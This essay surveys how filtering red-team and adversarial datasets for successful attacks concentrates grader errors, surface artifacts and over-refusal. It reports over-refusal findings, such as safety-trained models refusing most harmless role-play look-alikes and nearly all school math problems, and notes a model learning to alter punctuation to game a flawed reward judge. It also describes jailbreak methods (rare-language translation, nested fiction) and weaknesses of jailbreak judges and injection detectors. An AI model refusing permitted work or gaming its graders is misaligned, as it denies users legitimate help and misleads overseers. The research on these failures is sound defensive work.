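Developers still filter this way. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a training method that keeps an attack only if at least one of several replies from the target is both unsafe and helpful. It criticizes earlier work for carrying unsuccessful prompts over into later rounds. Zheng and colleagues' "original harmful prompts" include prompts from an existing jailbreak collection, but only those that succeeded against their target.

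The scores from 2021 are weak evidence of how large the effect would be today. The models in those experiments picked out words from a passage or chose between labels, and learned much of the task from the new data. A chatbot writes its own replies and can already answer most ordinary requests before safety training. This probably makes it less vulnerable to gaps in the new data, especially if the developer mixes in ordinary examples.

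Filtering may remove a much larger share of attacks now. In the 2021 question-answering experiment, about two-thirds of the adversarial questions on the selected passages had succeeded, so filtering removed only about a third of them. In the invented example with a 13.9% success rate, filtering removes 86% of the attacks. A random draw of 139 attacks would contain only about 19 successes, so it would have far less in common with the filtered set than the two training sets in the 2021 experiment had with each other.

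Recent work on larger models supports the idea that coverage matters. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) trained Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on parts of three multiple-choice datasets. It ranked the examples by five measures of difficulty, such as how low a probability a model gave the right answer, and compared the hardest examples with a random selection of the same size. The random selection was consistently competitive and often the best.

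To find out why, Pandia and colleagues sorted the full dataset into clusters of similar examples and measured how far each selection departed from the original mix. Selections that departed further gave lower accuracy, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Size may explain part of this, because smaller selections tend to miss more clusters and also give the model less to learn from. Stronger evidence is that choosing one example from each cluster worked at least as well as random selection. On Tülu 3, a much more varied training mixture, it beat every other method they tried when the selections were small. But they selected examples by difficulty, which isn't the same as whether an attack succeeds against the target model, and they didn't study safety.

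Other results on difficulty are mixed. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) ranked the examples in six datasets by difficulty, using the answers of thousands of language models. It found that neither easy nor hard training data gave consistent improvements across the whole range of difficulty. *The Harder The Better* (2025) found that training on about 5% of a general instruction dataset gave better results when the harder examples were chosen than when examples were chosen at random. However, even the random 5% beat the full dataset, so the original data may have been noisy enough for almost any careful selection to help.

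Reinforcement learning gives more reason to avoid extremes. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a small model trained on the three easiest levels of a mathematics dataset did better on the fourth level than one trained on all five. A random subset of the same size did worse than the full dataset, so the benefit came from leaving out the hardest problems rather than from training on fewer. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) trained models only on problems they had solved less than 5% of the time. Their performance on new problems rose at first, then fell sharply. In safety training, the corresponding dataset would contain only attacks that almost always work.

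The closest of these recent experiments to safety training involves a detector that flags malicious prompts before they reach a chatbot. In *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE*, Chen, Aranda and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write new attacks based on five existing ones. In one version, all five came from the original collection; in another, the detector had missed all five; and in a third, three came from the collection and two were attacks the detector had missed. The table gives the detector's accuracy on prompts that the researchers set aside at the start. Its initial accuracy on these prompts was 82.1%.

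| Source of the five existing attacks | Accuracy after 5 rounds | Accuracy after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 81.1% | 92.8% |
| Missed attacks only | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| Three from the collection, two missed | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| Original collection, with new attacks reworded | 93.9% | 94.1% |

Using missed attacks made the detector improve much faster, but after ten rounds the advantage over the original collection was only about one percentage point. The mixed version did nearly as well as the version with only missed attacks. Rewording the new attacks led to equally fast improvement even when all five existing attacks came from the original collection, which suggests that the detector mainly needed more variety. Chen and colleagues used missed attacks both as models for new ones and as training examples, so the results don't separate the two effects or directly test the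 success filter. But they suggest that a developer can get most of the benefit without modeling every new attack on a successful one.

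## Grading and labelling errors that the filter concentrates

Labelling errors may explain part of the poor results that Kaushik and colleagues got from their filtered questions. A success filter concentrates these errors because a correct answer looks like a model failure when the label is wrong. If a writer mistakenly labels a statement "entails" and the target model correctly answers "contradicts", the filter keeps the example because the two disagree. Similarly, if a judge mistakes a chatbot's harmless reply for a harmful one, the filter keeps the attack, which is called a *false success*.

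### Why a safer model gives dirtier data

Suppose a judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 3% of failures. The table shows what the filter keeps from 1,000 attacks as the target model improves.

| Attacks that truly succeed | Real successes kept | False successes kept | False share of the kept set | Success rate the judge reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 360 | 18 | 5% | 37.8% |
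| 10% | 90 | 27 | 23% | 11.7% |
| 2% | 18 | 29 | 62% | 4.7% |
| 0.5% | 4.5 | 30 | 87% | 3.4% |

The number of false successes hardly changes, while the real ones almost disappear. If *s* is the true success rate, *r* the share of real successes the judge catches and *f* the share of failures it wrongly flags, the false share of the kept set is

*f*(1 − *s*) / [*rs* + *f*(1 − *s*)]

With this judge, false successes outnumber real ones once the true success rate falls below about 3.2%. If the model were perfectly safe, the judge would still mark 3% of attacks as successful, and every attack in the training set would be a false success.

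Some developers keep attacking until they have a fixed number of successes, as Dinan and colleagues did with 1,000 per round. If 2% of attacks truly succeeded, reaching 1,000 apparent successes would take about 21,000 attacks, and about 620 of those successes would be false. Similarly, in Adversarial NLI, checkers confirmed a smaller share of apparent model errors after the target model became stronger.

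### How jailbreak judges go wrong

The simplest judges search a reply for stock phrases of refusal and count any reply without them as a successful attack. In 2024 Souly and colleagues introduced StrongREJECT, a grading method aimed at "empty" jailbreaks, in which the model doesn't refuse but says little of use. A refusal scores zero. Any other reply gets two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing. The score is the sum of the two ratings, minus 2, divided by 8. A vague, unconvincing answer rated 1 on both therefore also scores zero, and one rated 3 on both scores 0.5.

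The choice of judge can affect measured success rates more than the choice of attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared three judges on eight attacks, using 50 harmful requests and three models. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. Its success rate was 96.0% when judged by a search for refusal phrases, 62.7% by a trained classifier, and 2.7% by a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions. The attack ranked first of the eight with the first two judges and last with the third.

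One reason is that many replies, including 31 of the 50 final replies from one model, only translated the request back into English. A developer who filtered by refusal phrases would have filled the training set with these translations.

The classifier didn't always give higher success rates than the language model. For an attack that uses nested fictional scenes, the classifier gave 0% and the language model gave 37.3%. These replies have no human labels, so we can't tell how often each judge was wrong.

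Trivial grading faults can also change the results. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested seven models with a judge that looked for refusal phrases and very short replies. That judge gave Llama-3-8B an attack success rate of 16.8% and the newer Llama-3.1-8B 40.8%. A second judge, which read the content, gave them 17.2% and 18.4%.

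The first judge's list contained only straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals written with curly ones. At least 80 of the 472 successes it recorded were refusals of this kind. Llama-3.1-8B produced 49 of them, nearly half of the successes counted against it.

Gao (2026) measured such errors in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* by comparing four judges with existing human labels on 596 replies. The human majority labeled about 45% of the replies harmful. A classifier built for the task flagged about 53%, and a small general-purpose language model flagged 3%. The three general-purpose judges were all small and used a prompt that Gao hadn't tuned, so stronger judges might do much better.

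The classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, but judging by its published scores, it also flagged about 16% of the harmless ones, five times the rate in the worked example. If only 2% of attacks truly succeeded, nearly nine-tenths of those it kept as successful would in fact have failed.

Gao suggests correcting a reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, which was 83.5% on these replies. But precision depends on how common real successes are. At a true success rate of 2%, this classifier would report about 18%, and the correction would lower that only to about 15%. A standard formula from disease screening avoids the problem:

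true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

This recovers the 2% if *r* and *f* are the same for the new attacks as for the labeled replies. It still doesn't identify which of the kept attacks are false.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) comes closest to measuring errors in a filtered training set. It used a version of StrongREJECT to select replies that looked harmful. People then read 6,642 of these replies and rated 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 78% of the apparent successes were false. The paper reverses the two percentages, but it also reports that each higher harm score was rarer than the one below it, which couldn't be true if 78% of the replies were harmful.

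The raters weren't especially strict. They counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even when its instructions wouldn't have worked. But the sample wasn't random, and one of the attacks made up to 10,000 tries per request, so the 78% doesn't apply to red teaming in general. The judge in the worked example would do equally badly if about 0.9% of attacks truly succeeded.

The error rate *f* may also rise over time. Some automated attacks use a judge's scores to guide their search, which selects for replies that the judge misgrades. In this audit, human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat with more rounds of optimization. A developer who trains an attacker against one judge should therefore expect that judge to make more errors on the resulting attacks.

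### Examples that people disagree about

Some labels are neither right nor wrong, because careful people disagree. Li and Michael (2022), in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, explain why a search for model failures tends to find these examples. If *p* is the distribution of labels that people choose and *q* is the model's distribution, the model's average loss on an example is

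H(*p*) + KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

The first term is the entropy of people's labels, which is high when they disagree. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are from people's choices. A search for high loss finds examples where either term is large, but only the second reflects a fault in the model.

In an invented pool of 1,000 examples, people agree on 900 and split 60 to 40 on the other 100. The target model picks the majority label on the disputed examples and makes mistakes on 5% of the clear ones. If one person labels each example, that person will disagree with the model on 40 disputed examples and 45 clear ones. Disputed examples are 10% of the pool but 47% of the apparent failures. If the model's error rate on clear examples falls to 1%, disputed examples will make up 82% of the apparent failures.

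Requiring other people to agree with the writer's label helps, but it can overcorrect. With the original model, the disputed share drops from 47% to 12% if two more people must agree, and to 2% if four more must agree. With four, the training set contains far fewer disputed cases than the pool did.

Phang and colleagues had already found that selecting examples that a model gets wrong favors ones that annotators disagree about. To test how training on adversarial data affects a model's confidence, Li and Michael trained RoBERTa on ordinary NLI data, on Adversarial NLI alone, or on both, then tested it on about 3,100 examples with 100 human labels each. The three versions were about equally accurate, but the one trained only on Adversarial NLI was much more confident, especially where people disagreed, and adding ordinary data removed this difference.

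Li and Michael suspect that the agreement checks removed too many ambiguous examples. This is uncertain because most of Adversarial NLI's training examples are failed attempts that nobody checked, and because the datasets also differ in size and kinds of text.

In jailbreak grading, the disputed cases are often partial answers. Niloy and Rahaman's content judge counted 29.1% of attacks as successes, but rated only 2.6% as giving usable harmful content. The other successes gave some harmful content with heavy caveats or missing details. ReSI keeps only attacks with the top score, a rule that would discard most such answers, while the human raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted partial compliance as harmful. Neither rule is obviously wrong, but they would produce very different training sets.

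### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level academic questions, had the same problem. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors, describes how the test was built. Contributors tried each question on several leading models. Short-answer questions passed only if every model failed them, and multiple-choice questions only if at most one model answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions for human review.

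A question with a wrong official answer passes this screen easily, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. If 3% of the attempts had wrong official answers and all of these passed, they would make up about 16% of the 13,000 questions.

Human review didn't remove all of these errors. The reviewers had graduate degrees, but the organizers didn't expect them to verify every solution in full. The organizers later ran two audits, each with students from leading universities working through 200 questions, and fixed or removed questions with the kinds of fault the first audit found. The second audit gave an estimated expert disagreement rate of 15.4%.

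Other audits gave different figures. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, a nonprofit lab that builds AI tools for scientists, judged about 29% of the answers in those subjects incorrect or misleading. A later review of biology, chemistry and health questions, arranged by the test's organizers, found about 18% disagreement. That figure would have been 25% if one reviewer's objection had been enough to count a question. Reviewers also make mistakes, so part of the gap between audits comes from how many reviewers must agree that an answer is wrong.

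Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed the whole test, accepting 668 questions unchanged, repairing 1,143 and marking 689 as uncertain. Two teams of experts independently proposed each repair, models suggested further options, and a final group of experts decided. Some repairs changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so 1,143 isn't the number of wrong answers.

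Models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on items where the repair changed the question or the official answer. GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52% on these items and from 33% to 43% on the full set of text-only questions. The two gains imply that about a quarter of the text-only questions were changed in this way. Models also helped to find the errors, so some of the gain may come from corrections that moved the official answers closer to the models' answers.

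The organizers offered rewards for error reports and planned a regularly updated version. FutureHouse published a smaller set of vetted biology and chemistry questions. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* now lists HLE-Diamond, a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions.

### What a later model learns from false successes

The damage depends on the kind of error. Suppose the target model refused a harmful request, but the judge missed the refusal. In supervised training, the developer pairs the request with a safe reply, which is still correct. A model that already refuses the request learns almost nothing from this pair, so the error does little harm beyond wasting training time and making the dataset look larger than it is.

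The error is worse if the request was harmless and the target model was right to help, because the developer then pairs a legitimate question with a refusal. The model would almost never have refused, so this example pushes it hard toward refusing. Training therefore responds most strongly to the most damaging errors, which encourage over-refusal. Similarly, a wrong label in a classification dataset has the strongest effect when the model is confident of the correct answer.

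In reinforcement learning, a judge also scores the model's new replies, so even failing to recognise a refusal can do harm. If Niloy and Rahaman's first judge set the rewards, a refusal with a curly apostrophe could earn 0 and the same refusal with a straight one could earn 1, so the model would learn to change its punctuation. Similarly, if a judge mistakes safe explanations for harmful ones, the model could learn to stop explaining.

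### Adding a second check

The next table shows the effect of several remedies when 20 of 1,000 attacks (2%) truly succeed. Unless the table lists a different one, the first judge catches 90% of real successes and flags 3% of failures as successes.

| Method | Real successes kept | False successes kept | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 18.0 | 29.4 | 62% |
| One judge that catches 99% of real successes | 19.8 | 29.4 | 60% |
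| One strict judge that catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.1% | 12.0 | 1.0 | 8% |
| A second, equally good judge with independent errors | 16.2 | 0.9 | 5% |
| A second judge that is right 57% of the time | 10.3 | 12.6 | 55% |
| A person who reads each kept attack and is right 95% of the time | 17.1 | 1.5 | 8% |

Adding an independent second judge reduces the share of kept attacks that are false from 62% to 5% and loses only about two more real successes. Each independent check multiplies the odds that a kept attack is real by *r*/*f*, which is 30 here. But if the model improves until only 0.1% of attacks succeed, about half of the attacks that pass both checks will be false.

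Real judges are unlikely to be independent. The audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested this by giving four other judges a balanced sample of the replies that StrongREJECT had flagged. Their accuracy averaged at most 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. They often made the same mistakes, and one judge was right only 17% of the time when the other three were wrong. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. At 57% accuracy, a second judge would lower the false share only to about 55% and discard nearly half of the real successes.

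Repeating the attack helps catch judge mistakes that depend on the exact wording of each reply, but not cases where the attack reliably produces a reply that the judge misreads, such as a translation of the request. Requiring only one success in ten tries preserves variety, but if the judge wrongly flagged 3% of replies independently, an attack that never works would still pass about 26% of the time. A developer can use this rule to find candidates, but needs a better check before training on them.

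The audit recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request when measuring a model's safety. If 38% of flagged replies are real successes, five independent flagged replies have a 91% chance of including at least one real success. Collecting several replies therefore supports the conclusion that the model is vulnerable, but the false successes stay in the training data unless somebody removes them.

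A stricter definition of success can work well even if it misses many attacks. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) replaces one open-ended judgment with several simpler tasks for a language model, and accepts missed jailbreaks to avoid false positives. Its experiments used only small models as judges and targets. The table supports this priority when successes are rare. Catching 99% of real successes instead of 90% barely changes the share of labelled successes that are false, while cutting false alarms to 0.1% nearly removes the problem. However, the missed attacks may belong to particular families, which would narrow the data further.

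Human checking becomes more practical as the target model improves, because fewer attacks pass the first judge. In the worked case, a person reads 47 replies instead of 1,000. That person should check whether the request was harmful as well as whether the reply gave real help, since teaching the model to refuse harmless requests is the worse of the two mistakes. The checker's instructions also matter. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam concentrated on whether questions met the guidelines and let many wrong answers through.

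People also need to label a random sample of the attacks, including those the judge rejected, to estimate *r* and *f*. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 3% to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 labeled failures. If the true success rate is 2%, that one-point uncertainty means that anywhere from 52% to 69% of the kept attacks could be false successes.

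## Surface cues left in filtered data

A model can learn the wrong rule from a dataset even if every label is correct. Suppose the task is to decide whether a statement contradicts a passage. If most statements labeled "contradicts" contain the word "not", a model can score well by looking for that word, without comparing the statement to the passage. Researchers call a surface feature that predicts the label an *artifact*. Filtering can remove artifacts, but it can also create them. In safety data, artifacts can lead a model to refuse harmless requests.

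### Guessing the label from half of the question

SNLI, one of the ordinary NLI datasets behind Adversarial NLI, has well-known annotation artifacts. Its crowdworkers read a photo caption and wrote three statements: one that had to be true given the caption, one that might be true, and one that couldn't be. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the statements alone. Without the captions, it should have scored no higher than the 34% that comes from always choosing the most common label, but it scored 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI.

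The workers' habits explain much of this. To write a contradiction, they often used negation. To write a statement that was certainly true, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For statements that might be true, they added details such as a purpose, which made those statements longer. The example in the instructions contained some of the same tricks and may have encouraged these habits.

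More capable models that saw both texts also benefited from these habits. The best of three scored 93.4% on the examples that the simple classifier had guessed correctly and 72.7% on the rest. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar artifacts in statements written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's statements worked much better on other models' statements than on SNLI, so different models seem to share some habits, and automated attackers may share some too.

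Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting every example the simple classifier gets right can create a new artifact. Suppose 100 statements contain the word "no", and 80 of them are contradictions. If the filter deletes those 80, none of the remaining 20 is a contradiction, so a model can learn to rule out that label whenever it sees the word. Deletion also removes examples that teach valid lessons, such as that a dog is an animal. The researchers suggested balancing the cue across the labels instead, for example by keeping ten statements with "no" for each label.

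### From SWAG to HellaSwag

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) tried to remove artifacts while building the *SWAG* dataset. Each question gives the start of a video caption and four possible endings. The correct ending comes from the real caption, and a language model generated the other three.

The language model wrote 1,023 wrong endings for each caption, and the researchers started with a small selection of them. They split the questions at random, trained classifiers on 80% to tell real endings from machine-written ones, and tested them on the other 20%. They then replaced wrong endings that the classifiers easily spotted with ones that were harder to spot, and repeated the process with new random splits until the classifiers did little better than chance. Finally, crowdworkers removed endings that were gibberish or better than the real one.

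The classifiers used only stylistic features, such as length, word choice and how predictable the text was. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the best models at the time scored below 60%. BERT soon reached 86.7%.

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why in *HellaSwag*. BERT still scored 74.8% when they trained and tested it on the endings without the captions, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words in each ending. It had apparently learned to recognize machine-written text from cues that the original classifiers had missed.

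They then reran the filter on SWAG's machine-written endings with BERT as the classifier. BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, because too few of the endings could pass for human writing. When the endings came from a better language model, GPT, accuracy fell below 30%. A filter can't produce a good dataset if every candidate has the same flaw.

HellaSwag used GPT as the writer and BERT as the filter, and added how-to articles to the video captions. BERT scored 47.3% on it, compared with 95.6% for people. A BERT model trained on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so most of what it had learned from SWAG didn't carry over.

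The stronger filter also selected some bad questions. On the video captions, people initially chose the right ending only 60% of the time, because many of the endings marked wrong were reasonable. As with jailbreak judges, some apparent model failures were errors in the answer key. Several rounds of human checking raised human accuracy to 94% and made the questions easier for BERT.

### HellaSwag under later models

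HellaSwag also contained cues that later models could use. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) removed the start of each passage and had models choose an ending without it. On average, 68% of their choices were the same as with the full passage. In one comparison, all ten models answered the same 18% of the questions correctly without the start.

The wrong endings often had flaws that made them easy to spot. Chizhov and colleagues used a language model to review all 10,042 validation questions. They found faulty grammar or typos in the wrong endings of 68.6% of questions, compared with 24.1% for the correct endings. In 85.1% of questions, at least one wrong ending contained implausible wording. On a sample of these judgments, the language model agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

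Memorization of the answers is unlikely to be the main reason the models' choices stayed the same, because many of those choices were wrong. The models probably chose whichever ending read most naturally. In 2019, BERT was poor at identifying which endings read naturally, so a filter based on it let the clumsy ones through.

Eight percent of the questions had more than one good answer. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) gives the example of a man who stands before a running track and looks into the distance. In the ending marked correct, he runs down the track into a sand pit, but he could just as well walk off the track, which is one of the endings marked wrong.

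Chizhov and colleagues also compared HellaSwag with two other commonsense tests, PIQA and Winogrande. Without the questions, the language model Gemma 3 12B scored 64.6% on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%. On the other two tests, where guessing gives 50%, it scored 77.1% on PIQA and 49.8% on Winogrande. Winogrande was therefore the only test on which the model did no better than guessing. Winogrande's creators had used a filter called AFLite, but Chizhov and colleagues attribute the result to the test's single-word answers, which leave little room for clues.

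### How AFLite works

AFLite deletes examples from an existing dataset, so it doesn't need a supply of machine-written replacements. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it on SNLI and other datasets. It has five steps:

1. Train a strong model, such as RoBERTa, on a random tenth of the data. Set that tenth aside, and use the model to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers that represents its content.
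2. Split the remaining examples at random many times. For each split, train a simple linear classifier on one part and use it to predict the labels of the other part.
3. Score each example by how often the classifiers predicted its label correctly when they hadn't trained on it.
4. Delete the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, if their scores reach a chosen threshold.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until too few examples reach the threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

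An example that was held out in 20 splits and classified correctly in 19 of them scores 0.95. The classifiers never trained on it in those splits, so they must have used patterns that it shares with other examples. Repeating the procedure matters because each deletion changes those patterns. When Le Bras and colleagues deleted the same number of examples in a single pass, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the remaining data, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure.

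The table shows accuracy on SNLI before and after filtering. AFLite filtered both the training and the test examples. Human accuracy is based on the original annotators' labels.

| | Full dataset | Random sample | After AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 550,000 | 92,000 | 92,000 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, statements only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

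The smaller training set explains little of RoBERTa's 30-point drop, since training on a random sample of the same size lowered its score by only about four points. AFLite also removed many of the cues in the statements, but a model given only the statements still scored 48.5%, well above the one-third expected from guessing. The filter removes only the patterns that its linear classifiers can find, and those patterns depend on which model supplies the numbers in the first step.

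The ten-point drop in human performance suggests that the filtered data also contains a larger share of ambiguous or mislabeled examples. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledged that the filter may have deleted some examples that were simply easy.

### Does AFLite improve training data?

Le Bras and colleagues tested AFLite as a way of preparing training data, using a milder version that kept 182,000 SNLI examples. Training RoBERTa on these examples instead of the full dataset raised its accuracy on all three kinds of item in HANS, the test of misleading word overlap. The scores rose from 88.4% to 94.1%, from 28.2% to 46.3% and from 21.7% to 38.5%. Training on a random sample of the same size gave lower scores than the full dataset on all three.

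These gains are impressive but call for some caution. Results varied a lot between runs, and the tests included only items where the statement doesn't follow from the passage, so a model that had simply become less likely to answer "entails" would also have improved. On Adversarial NLI, where all the models were trained further on each round's data, the AFLite version gained 6.6 points in round 1, 0.8 in round 2 and 2.7 in round 3. Results on two other sets of tests were mixed.

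The benefit also depends on how much useful data the filter discards. An image classifier trained on all of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, scored 20.6% on a set of unusual photographs. When trained only on the 40% of images that AFLite kept, it scored 10.4%, about half as much. That was still better than the 8.5% it scored when trained on a random 40%.

Differences in the data and tests help explain why filtering helped here but usually hurt in the experiment by Kaushik and colleagues. SNLI is large and repetitive, and models that rely on the shortcuts AFLite tries to remove do badly on HANS. Kaushik's team used much smaller datasets and tested on many kinds of ordinary question. AFLite also looks for patterns shared across examples, while a success filter checks only whether the target model failed, so it leaves in place any obvious feature that all the successful attacks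 share.

### When the form of a request predicts refusal

The problem is worse in safety data because a success filter keeps only harmful requests, unless the judge makes a mistake. The developer pairs each one with a safe reply, usually a refusal. A harmless story or role-play request can't pass the filter, since answering it isn't a failure. If many successful attacks use role-play, role-play appears in the training data mainly alongside refusals.

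A hypothetical training set pairs 500 successful attacks with refusals and 500 ordinary requests with helpful answers. Role-play appears in 300 of the attacks but only 3 of the ordinary requests, so 99% of the role-play examples end in refusal. Adding 500 more ordinary requests, 3 of them role-play, lowers that figure only to 98%. If the developer instead replaces 297 of the ordinary requests that don't use role-play with harmless ones that do, the figure falls to 50%, the same as in the training set as a whole. Role-play then no longer predicts refusal, and the model has to rely on the content of the request.

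The filter can strengthen the link between surface cues and refusal by deleting the undisguised harmful requests that the target model already refuses. Those requests would have shown the model that harmful content calls for refusal in any form.

A type of prompt can be common among attacks even when most prompts of that type are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is a jailbreak, and 90% of jailbreaks use role-play, compared with 5% of harmless requests. Then fewer than 2% of role-play requests are jailbreaks, but a model trained on the invented set would have learned to refuse nearly all of them. Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that their defender's refusals of fictional prompts are partly a strength, because most jailbreaks involve pretending, but that doesn't mean most fictional prompts are jailbreaks.

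### Tests of over-refusal

Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a question about how to kill a Python process, which contains a violent word but only asks how to stop a computer program. XSTest combines 250 harmless prompts of this general kind with 200 harmful ones for contrast. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) reports that XSTest's creators attributed refusals of the harmless prompts to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models react to particular words rather than to meaning.

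OR-Bench is much larger. It has about 80,000 prompts that models may wrongly refuse, a smaller set of especially difficult ones, and some harmful prompts to catch models that answer everything. In its results, safer models tended to refuse more harmless requests. These tests reveal problems that don't appear with ordinary questions, as XSTest did for the defender trained by Markasserithodi's team.

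Detectors that screen text for prompt injections have a similar weakness. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that some had learned to flag text as an attack for containing words such as "ignore", and introduced a test called NotInject that puts such words in harmless sentences. *CAPTURE* (2025) added harmless examples with these words to both a detector's training data and its tests.

### Measuring the effect of adversarial training

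Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) ran the clearest experiment so far in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They ran each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts 64 times on Llama-3-8B and had three judges vote on every reply. They kept the 2,388 prompts that succeeded at least once but not every time, and paired each with one of the model's own safe replies. They then trained one version of the model on the half of these prompts that succeeded most often, and another on a random half.

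A control version was trained on ordinary harmless requests. Two more versions were trained on the same jailbreaks mixed with an equal number of harmless look-alikes, such as long role-play prompts, which resemble jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful. The table gives the rates on separate test prompts. The two look-alike columns come from different collections, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix.

| Training data | Successful attacks | Refused look-alikes (WildJailbreak) | Refused look-alikes (WildGuardMix) | Refused ordinary requests |
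|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.2% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary harmless requests | 12.8% | 32.4% | 28.4% | 4.7% |
| Most successful half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 80.4% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 74.3% | 35.7% |
| Most successful half, plus look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 14.3% |
| Random half, plus look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 16.7% |

Training on jailbreaks alone made the model refuse about four-fifths of the harmless look-alikes and a third of ordinary requests. The control version changed much less, so fine-tuning in general didn't cause these refusals. Adding look-alikes to the training data greatly reduced them, but it also let more attacks through. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, showed the same pattern more strongly, refusing 90% to 94% of look-alikes after training on jailbreaks alone and 52% to 72% after training on the mixture.

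When the training data included look-alikes, the most successful half of the jailbreaks gave better protection than a random half but led to more false refusals. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a wider range of jailbreaks teaches the model to make finer distinctions. The most successful jailbreaks may also push the model harder toward refusing, because it starts with a lower probability of giving a safe reply to them.

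Both halves left out the 2,607 prompts that never succeeded, so the experiment can't show how much over-refusal a developer would avoid by keeping failed attacks. Those attacks would also be paired with refusals, so breaking the link between form and refusal would still require harmless examples.

### Which harmless examples help

Harmless examples work best when they closely match the harmful ones. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took harmful training requests and removed only the harmful part. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video was reduced to the harmless idea of making a video. A version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests. After training on the harmful originals alone, it refused all of the cleaned-up ones. When the researchers added ordinary harmless data and gave it four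 times as much weight, the model still refused 71%.

They then compared about 22,000 ordinary examples with 248 harmless ones made from the harmful training requests (the matched data). The model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems with the ordinary data and 1% with the matched data. It refused nearly all of OR-Bench's difficult prompts with the ordinary data and 59% with the matched data. On one test, harmful requests succeeded 1.4% of the time with the ordinary data and 8% with the matched data, compared with 86% before training.

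Refusing almost every mathematics problem is an extreme result, so this training was probably harsher than what a careful developer would use. Xue and colleagues also detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can miscount them. Still, the gap between 96% and 1% is far too large to come from counting errors, and it shows that a few well-chosen examples can matter more than a lot of ordinary data.

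Changing the safe replies can help too. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests. When replies to the harmful requests began with a stock refusal and then gave a reason, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts. When the replies gave only the reason, the model answered 71%, and its average failure rate on four jailbreak tests stayed about the same. Reasons that named the harmful action led to 80% of the harmless prompts being answered, compared with 66% for vague reasons.

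Kim and Kim compare the stock refusal to the artifacts in NLI data. Because the same opening sentence follows every harmful request, the model can learn to produce it in response to surface cues, whereas a specific reason for refusing depends on the request's content. A developer who pairs every successful attack with the same apology therefore makes it easier for the model to learn to refuse based on surface cues.

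Developers can also filter the harmless examples too strictly. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a collection of 18 types of harmless prompts that look dangerous, including fiction and satire. A prompt stays in the collection only if the target model gives an answer that passes a check. This ensures a good reply to train on but removes prompts that the model wrongly refuses. Gupta and colleagues tried each prompt four times and kept it if the model answered at least once, so they lost only about 9% of the prompts, but those were the ones the model most needed to learn to answer. A developer could keep them by having a person or another model write the missing answers.

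## How jailbreak datasets are filtered and what training on them teaches

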